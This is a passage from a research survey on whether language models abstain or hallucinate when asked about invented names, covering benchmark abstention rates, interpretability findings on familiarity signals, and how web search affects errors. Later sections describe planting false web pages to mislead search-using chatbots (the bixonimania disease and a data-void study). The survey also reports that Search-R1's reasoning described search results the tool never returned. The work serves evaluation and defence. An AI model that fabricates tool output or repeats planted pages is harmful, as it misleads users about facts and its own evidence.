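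Abstention rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-4.1 to 55.9% for GPT-OSS 20B. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, each gave an overview that matched the entity for 38.8% of the questions, so they seem to know about equally many entities. But Llama abstained on 31.2% of all questions and described the wrong thing on 30.0%, while Gemma abstained on 2.5% and described the wrong thing on 58.7%. The automatic check agreed with human judgments only 79% of the time, but the difference between the two models is too large for random errors to explain easily.

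Robertson and colleagues also point out the downside of abstaining too much. GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 both declined about half of the questions, while GPT-5 declined only 10%. When GPT-5 answered, it described the wrong entity 8.2% of the time, close to GPT-5 mini's 7.7%. GPT-5 evidently had more relevant knowledge, so it could answer more questions at a similar level of risk.

Larger models were also much better at identifying the entity. Models with 8B to 32B parameters described the wrong entity in 54.8% of their attempted answers, against 11.9% for the larger commercial models. The share of wrong facts among answers about the right entity fell less, by about 25 points. A large model is therefore more likely to give a mostly correct description with one or two invented details, which may be harder to notice than a description of the wrong entity.

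Five models appear in both KGHaluBench and PhantomBench. The table compares how often they abstained when asked about real entities and when asked what an invented entity is.

| Model | Abstains on real entities | Abstains on invented entities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.5% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2% | 92.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 55.9% | 38.5% |

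For the first four models, the two rates rise together, and all four abstained much more often on invented entities than on real ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro looks particularly selective because it almost never declined to describe a real entity. GPT-OSS 20B abstained more than any other model in KGHaluBench but explained most of the invented entities in PhantomBench.

Differences between the tests could explain some of this reversal. KGHaluBench requires several details at once and used the model's default reasoning setting, while the PhantomBench figure is for low effort. At medium effort, GPT-OSS still abstained on only 42.3% of the questions it finished. A model that often says "I don't know" about real entities may still accept many invented ones.

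### An internal signal of whether a name is familiar

These patterns may arise because models have an internal signal of whether they know an entity but do not always use it well. The best direct evidence comes from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025), which used sparse autoencoders to break down the numbers inside a model into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features were active when the model could recall facts about an athlete or a film, and others when it could not.

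To test whether these features affect the answers, Ferrando and colleagues changed them while the model was running. Strengthening the feature for unknown entities could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew. Changing the features could also make the model invent facts about unknown entities it would otherwise have declined to discuss. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the features change while the question stays the same.

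Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of features that leads the model to answer "I don't know" is active by default, and features for known entities switch it off. They propose that the model hallucinates when a name is familiar enough to switch off this default but the model hasn't learned the answer. For example, when they asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper he did not write.

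This fits the results on obscure papers and artworks. An invented artist's name leaves the default refusal active, while a real name that appeared a few times in training may switch it off. This mechanism could also explain why mixed species names are so effective at causing hallucination, since each of the two words may be familiar. But neither study tested mixed names.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied how a model decides between answering and abstaining. Just before a model writes its first word, it gives every possible next token a score. They divided the tokens into those that typically begin an abstention and all the others, and subtracted the best score in one group from the best in the other:

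Δ = highest score for a token that begins an answer − highest score for a token that begins an abstention

If Δ is positive, the model leans towards answering. For one question with no answer, a small Qwen model had a Δ of 3.25, so its best answering token was about 26 times as likely as its best abstaining one (e^3.25 ≈ 26). Across ten models and three datasets, the sign of Δ matched whether the model then answered or abstained 97.6% of the time.

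The score Δ also helps distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. In a random pair with one of each, Δ is higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time, on average. Even so, Δ was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, meaning the model leaned towards answering them.

To find out why, Nguyen and colleagues split Δ into contributions from the model's components:

Δ = κ + *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₖ

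Here each *v* is the contribution of one component, and κ collects a few remaining terms. Positive contributions favor answering and negative ones favor abstaining. Switching components on and off showed that a small share of them, typically about 5%, had most of the influence on the decision. Those that favor answering tend to come earlier in the model, while those that favor abstaining tend to come later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

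Strengthening the components that favor abstaining reduced wrongly attempted answers from 29.6% to 19.7% of unanswerable questions, but raised needless refusals from 32.0% to 41.5% of answerable ones. Cautious and willing models differ by roughly the same trade-off. A small classifier trained on the contributions did better, raising the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4% and cutting needless refusals to 12.7%. The reported figures imply that the two kinds of question were equally common. If so, wrongly attempted answers fell only to about 25%, and most of the improvement came from refusing fewer answerable questions.

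The study used three datasets to find these components. One contains questions with no definite answer, and the other two supply text that lacks the necessary information. The study supports the general idea that a model can contain useful information about when to abstain and still answer. However, none of the datasets was designed to test invented names, so the study doesn't show that the same components handle unfamiliar names.

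The idea could also explain why such similar models behave so differently. Ferrando and colleagues found the familiarity features in models before chat training, and the same features affected refusals afterwards, which suggests that chat training uses an existing signal. Two models could therefore detect unfamiliar names equally well, even if one has learned to abstain and the other to answer anyway. Measuring these features in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 on the same invented names would test this. If the features separate real names from invented ones equally well in both models, Gemma 3 still has the signal but has learned to answer despite it.

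## Repeating the test with retrieval or web search

A model that can search the web can look up an invented name and find nothing, so it doesn't have to recognize on its own that the name is unfamiliar. This should make the test much easier, and apparently does for some chatbots. But search can go wrong at several points, and some of the resulting errors look better supported than a guess made without searching.

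### From the question to the search result

Suppose a user asks who runs Dalete Systems, one of SyntHal's invented companies. For search to lead to the right reply, the model has to complete four steps:

1. **Decide to search.** If the question seems easy, the model may answer from memory, and the search tool makes no difference.
2. **Write a query that keeps the name intact.** A search for "Dalet Systems CEO" would find Dalet, a real company that makes software for broadcasters.
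3. **Notice that the results are about something else.** Search engines usually return the closest matches they have, so a search for the correct name may also bring up Dalet.
4. **Treat the missing match as evidence.** The model has to conclude that the company probably doesn't exist and tell the user so.

*DeepSearchQA* (2026), a test for AI research agents, describes the last step as distinguishing "I have not found it yet" from "It does not exist." A failed search is stronger evidence that something doesn't exist when search usually finds real things of the same kind. Suppose half of the companies users ask about are real and search never finds a page about an invented one. If search finds 95% of the real companies, a failed search leaves a 5% chance that the company exists (0.05 / 1.05). If it finds only 60% of them, the chance is 29% (0.40 / 1.40). "I could find no trace of it" is therefore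 a better reply than a flat denial for a village shop, which search may miss even if it exists.

The false acceptance rate now measures this whole chain as well as the model's ability to recognize unfamiliar names. A model without that ability could get a perfect score by looking up every name. Another could recognize *Penapis lusitanica* as unfamiliar and search for it, but still fail by describing a real species of *Penapis* from the results.

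### Live search and supplied documents

Some tests skip the search and give the model documents that don't contain the answer. FaithEval (2024) includes questions of this type. Scores are easier to compare because every model reads the same text, but these tests leave out the first two steps. The correct reply is also weaker, because "the documents do not mention it" can be true of a real company. The model never has to conclude that nothing has the name.

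In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) let search agents (models that can call a search tool repeatedly) write their own queries, but controlled what a search could find. For 557 real questions, they removed the Wikipedia articles containing the answers from the collection of 21 million passages that the tool searched. The tool still returned the closest remaining passages. All the agents gave many wrong answers, and 65% of those answers copied words from an irrelevant passage.

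The researchers then changed what the tool returned when the answer was missing. The table shows how often two of the agents abstained on the 257 questions from one of the two question sets.

| What the tool returned | Qwen3-8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages | 15.2% | 15.6% |
| The same passages with a low-confidence warning | 20.6% | 17.5% |
| An empty list | 85.6% | 25.3% |
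| A message that it found nothing reliable | 90.7% | 34.2% |
| That message, plus advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 94.9% | 69.6% |

Qwen's problem came almost entirely from the irrelevant text. It abstained when given an empty list, but a warning above the same passages had little effect. Haiku abstained on most of the questions only when given the advice.

Two larger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, abstained on less than 3% of these questions even after the message that the tool had found nothing reliable. They answered from memory instead, and Opus was right on 46.3% of the questions and wrong on the same share. Answering from memory is defensible here because the subjects are real, but it would never be right for an invented name. The models might abstain more on invented names, since they have learned nothing about them, but this experiment can't show whether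 they would. A system prompt instruction to answer "unknown" when there was no supporting evidence had more effect than the tool's message, raising abstention from 0.4% to 21.4% for Opus and from 0.8% to 11.3% for Sonnet.

Search-R1, a small model trained to search with rewards for correct answers, almost never abstained. When the search tool reported finding nothing and the model answered wrongly, its written reasoning described a result the tool had never returned 72% of the time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a general explanation for this behavior. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while abstaining earns nothing. This is still true when a search finds no convincing answer.

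Before a search tool can report that a search failed, it has to detect the failure, which is difficult for ordinary questions. Chandradevan and colleagues tried a simple detector based on the search engine's relevance scores. It caught 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other. A language model that read the passages caught 61% and 71%, but it also blocked 28% and 36% of the answerable questions. Invented names should be easier to detect, because the tool could check whether the exact name appears in the results. That check would also reject a real name that the user had misspelled.

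### What researchers have observed on invented names

Jung and Gonen report that recent versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude search the web before answering, and that this often leads them to abstain when asked about invented names. They think this happens because the search returns no matches. This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it is an informal observation with no count of names or answers.

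They give three reasons why search doesn't solve the problem. First, a search for a rare real term may return a few matches, and the model may still make things up because it learned so little about the term in training. Second, search may work less well in languages other than English, so models would abstain too often on things that exist. Third, many organizations can't let a model search the web because of privacy, security or cost, and some of them work in fields such as health and national security, where errors do the most harm.

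In *From Intent to Evidence*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 296 questions in two languages to 16 systems, including commercial research agents. One of the four types of question tests whether a system can establish that something in the question doesn't exist. The research agents did fairly well on this type and sometimes matched models that reason without searching. If they never did better than that, search gave them no clear advantage. But the study compared different systems, so it can't show how search affected any one of them. The questions were very hard, and the best system averaged only 19.9% across the four types.

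### False premises with search off and on

The best measurement of how search affects a model comes from Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. They asked nine models the same questions with and without a search tool and used the same judge model for both. One group of questions has false premises, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" Each is matched with a similar answerable question, such as how many cubs a tiger gives birth to. The table shows the results for this group when models could search Wikipedia.

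| Model | Correct on answerable questions, search off | Search on | Abstains on false premises, search off | Search on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 58.3% | 67.7% | 63.2% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 57.3% | 69.3% | 63.5% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.7% | 67.2% | 67.4% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.1% | 60.9% | 77.7% | 64.2% |
| Hermes 3 3B | 24.0% | 56.8% | 83.4% | 33.7% |
| Average of all nine | 50.8% | 65.3% | 69.6% | 60.7% |

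With search, every model did better on the answerable questions, but on average the models got worse at rejecting false premises. Much of that decline comes from Hermes, a very small model. Excluding Hermes, average abstention fell only from 67.8% to 64.1%, and two of the other eight models improved slightly. The test probably has about 180 false-premise questions, so a change of a few points in one model could be due to chance.

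The two smallest models abstained most without search, and their abstention fell the most when search was added. They could also correctly answer the fewest questions, so much of their abstention may have come from a general lack of knowledge rather than from detecting the false premise. Search then gave them text they could use to build an answer.

To see what kind of text matters, Xie and colleagues had a language model sort the documents retrieved for all types of unanswerable question into those that seemed to support an answer and those that indicated there was none. Six models abstained on 89–99% of questions when they had retrieved only documents indicating that there was no answer, and on 16–20% when they had retrieved only documents that seemed to support one. However, the two groups contain different questions, and a premise that many documents contradict may be easier to reject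 even without retrieval.

In a second, more direct test of the cause, the researchers added ten artificial documents for each question to the searchable collection, with the documents stating that the question had no answer. Average abstention rose by only 3.6 percentage points, perhaps because the search seldom ranked the new documents highly. Telling the models that they could abstain worked better, raising abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%, but it lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points.

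These results may exaggerate the harm that search does with invented names, because a search for a new invented name returns no pages about it, unlike a search about tigers and eggs, which returns many pages about tigers. The study includes some questions from *ALCUNA*, the early test with artificial entities, but it groups them with other questions about missing context, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", and gives no separate score for invented entities.

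### Long answers about real subjects

Fan and colleagues tested two leading models on HALLUHARD's long conversations, with and without web search. The questions in these conversations are about real things, so they test how well models report what they find rather than how they react to finding nothing. The table gives the hallucination rates.

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking, search off | Search on | Claude Opus 4.5, search off | Search on |
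|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Opus on coding, but both increases could be due to chance. With up to 1,500 legal claims and 600 coding answers per model, the margins of error on the differences are at least 3.4 points for legal cases and 5.0 points for coding.

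The judging of these answers is much more elaborate than for invented names. Outside coding, it works claim by claim:

1. A language model picks out factual claims that come with a citation, and the researchers sample up to five from each answer.
2. A second step writes search queries and collects up to five possible sources at a time. It repeats this up to five times, stopping when it has enough evidence.
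3. The program opens the full text of a few sources, including PDFs, and keeps the passages most relevant to the claim.
4. A judge model decides whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim fails if either answer is no, and partial support isn't enough.

Reading a source's full text matters because an answer can pair a correct citation with an invented detail. An earlier method, SAFE, uses only the short extracts on a search results page. The new judge agreed with human annotators on whether a source supports a claim 87.9% of the time, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. For coding, where citations are rare, a judge model checks the whole answer for packages, functions or installation commands that don't exist.

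For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report the two kinds of failure separately.

| Model | Cited source does not exist as described | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search off | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking, search on | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search off | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search on | 7.0% | 29.5% |

The two columns overlap because a claim that cites a nonexistent source is also unsupported. Subtracting the first column from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source but misreport it. For Opus, this share fell from 45.4% to 22.6%. For GPT-5.2, it barely changed, from 47.2% to 46.2%, so nearly all of its improvement on research questions came from citing fewer nonexistent sources.

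Fan and colleagues suggest that the models struggle because they can't open PDFs from the links they find, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus cited more encyclopedic sources, so some of Opus's advantage may come from choosing pages it could read. For invented names, the closest equivalent to misreporting a real source is answering a question about Dalete Systems with information from a page about Dalet.

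### Google's separate scores for memory and search

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of tests from Google that scores closed-book and search questions separately. The closed-book part has 2,104 questions and the search part has 1,884. In the search part, every model uses the same search engine, Brave, so differences between models don't come from the search engine.

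| Model | Correct, closed-book | Abstains, closed-book | Correct, search | Abstains, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% | 83.8% | 4.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% | 63.9% | 12.6% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 77.7% | 9.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 14.0% | 73.2% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% | 22.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's similar scores on the two parts don't show that search did almost nothing for it, because the parts use different questions. Cheng and colleagues kept only closed-book questions that five open models had answered wrongly. For the search part, they removed questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without searching, and many of the rest require several steps. A model could need search for almost every question in the second part and still get a similar score in both.

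The table does show that a model can be good at finding facts even if it is weak at recalling them. GPT-5 mini correctly answered 67.9% of the search questions but only 16.0% of the closed-book questions, mostly because it abstained on the closed-book ones. But every question in both parts has an answer, so abstaining never counts as correct. Adding a few hundred questions about invented names to each part would show whether the models that search well also abstain when there is nothing to find.

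### When a search finds a false page

An invented name has no real pages about it, so a single false page may come first in the search results. A well-known example is bixonimania, an eye condition that Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team made up. They published two blog posts and two preprints (papers without peer review) about it in early 2024, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

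The bixonimania papers contained obvious clues that they were fake. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser," at least one paper stated that it was entirely made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot nevertheless called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition," and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light.

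A closed-book model might have accepted the name anyway, as many models do with invented diseases, and the team doesn't seem to have asked about a second invented disease that it had kept offline. Stronger evidence that the pages had an effect comes from conversations in which the user never mentioned the name, because a model is very unlikely to produce it by chance. In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says she described pink eyelids and time spent at a screen. The chatbots first suggested common conditions, like conjunctivitis and allergies, and eventually suggested bixonimania.

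It's less clear how the word reached the chatbots, but live search probably explains at least some of the answers. Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how web text enters training data, but at most a few months passed between the first posts and the April answers. Developers usually take longer than that to collect text, train a model and release it. A log of the pages each chatbot retrieved would have settled the question.

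The false evidence also grew as other researchers cited the preprints and a peer-reviewed paper described bixonimania as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström thinks this made it look more credible to the chatbots. Checking for a peer-reviewed source is normally a sensible precaution, but a model that did so would then have found one.

*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) studies planted pages more systematically. A *data void* is a topic with little or no coverage on the web. The researchers chose 56 such topics, including made-up conspiracies, and used ChatGPT-5.2 to write a web page about each. Using one model, with people checking the pages, kept the style and level of detail similar, so it is easier to test which features of a page lead a model to repeat it. The bixonimania pages varied too much for such a comparison.

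A test of invented names could use the same method on a small scale. The tester would randomly split the names into two groups and add false pages about only the first group's names, one page per name, to a private search collection. The difference in acceptance between the groups would measure how easily false pages mislead the model, and no one would have to put a fake disease on the public web.

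### Test names that end up online

Publishing a list of invented names can spoil a test that uses web search even before any developer trains a model on the list. A search for *Penapis lusitanica* can now find the HalluLens paper, which gives the name as an example of something that doesn't exist. A model that reads the paper will pass without having to interpret an empty search result.

*Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of this problem. At the first, the search results contain links that reveal the name of the test or the number of a question. At the second, the agent finds the context of the question, which narrows the search. At the third, it finds the answer itself. For most tests, only the third level fully reveals the answer, but when a test uses invented names, any of the three can, because a model that learns that a name comes from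 a hallucination test can infer that the name is invented.

Published names can also make a model look worse. If someone posts the chatbot's answer about the supposed caddisfly *Psychomyiella retortus* without the explanation, a later search may find what looks like a real description. Invented research papers are a particular risk because a model could find a record of a paper that another model made up. According to *Per-Entity Bias Mapping for AI Visibility* (2026), Google Scholar creates records for documents that don't exist, which allows invented citations to enter its index.

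Making new names for each evaluation also avoids most of these problems, if the tester searches the web for them just before the test and keeps them private until it is over. Afterward, the tester can check the search logs for pages that contained any of the names. Any name found this way should be reported separately, because the model's answer no longer shows how it handles a failed search.

### A fair comparison

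To measure the effect of search, a tester should ask the same model about the same names once with search off and once with it on, keeping the wording and the judge the same. The tester should also ask each question in a separate conversation, because Xie and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini abstained less on an unanswerable question when the earlier questions in the conversation had been answerable.

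The tester should log whether the model searched, what it searched for and which pages it received. Saving the pages also lets others repeat the test later, when a live search might return different pages. The judge should see only the final answer, without links that reveal whether search was on.

Suppose, as an illustration, that a tester asks about 500 invented names. The model accepts 150 of them without search and 60 with it.

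| | Rejected with search | Accepted with search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted without search** | 110 | 40 | 150 |
| **Rejected without search** | 330 | 20 | 350 |
| **Total** | 440 | 60 | 500 |

The false acceptance rate falls from 30% to 12%. Search corrected 110 errors, but the model also accepted 20 names that it had rejected without search. Two separate samples of names would show the fall and hide those 20. As in a comparison of two wordings, using the same names both times also narrows the margin of error, though only slightly here. If *b* is the number of corrected names, *c* the number of newly accepted ones and *n* the total, then:

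difference = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = (110 − 20) / 500 = 18 points

95% margin = 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *n*) / *n* = 1.96 × √113.8 / 500 = 4.2 points

With two separate samples of 500 names, the margin would be about 4.9 points.

Search may not have caused all 20 new errors, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. The tester should therefore run the test twice without search. If the model accepts 15 names in the second run that it rejected in the first, most of the 20 errors may be random variation. If it accepts only two such names, search probably caused most of the errors, and the logs should show which pages misled the model.

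The logs can also show where the remaining errors come from. To continue the illustration, the 60 acceptances might divide like this:

| What happened | Names | Accepted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model did not search | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| It searched and found nothing similar | 250 | 5 | 2% |
| It searched and found something similar | 150 | 25 | 17% |

Half of the errors would come from the 100 names, a fifth of the total, that the model never looked up. Making it search every time might therefore help more than making it read results more carefully. But the model chose which names to look up, so the 100 it skipped may differ from the rest. A third run that requires a search for every name would test whether searching every time reduces errors. A fourth run, with a tool that always returns an empty list, would separate the effect of having a search tool from the effect of what it finds.

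Real names are as necessary here as in a closed-book test. Suppose the tester also asks about 500 real companies, many of them small, and the model abstains on 50 of them without search and 110 with it. Its balanced accuracy rises only from 80% to 83%, because with search it abstains more often on real companies that have little presence on the web. The tester should also check the model's answers about real companies, since it may find the right company and still misreport the contents of the page it retrieved.

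No published study appears to have run this full design with invented names. Xie and colleagues come closest. They use the same questions, the same judge and answerable controls, but their false premises mostly concern familiar things such as tigers. Replacing those questions with new ones about invented and rare real names, and publishing the search logs, would supply most of what is missing.
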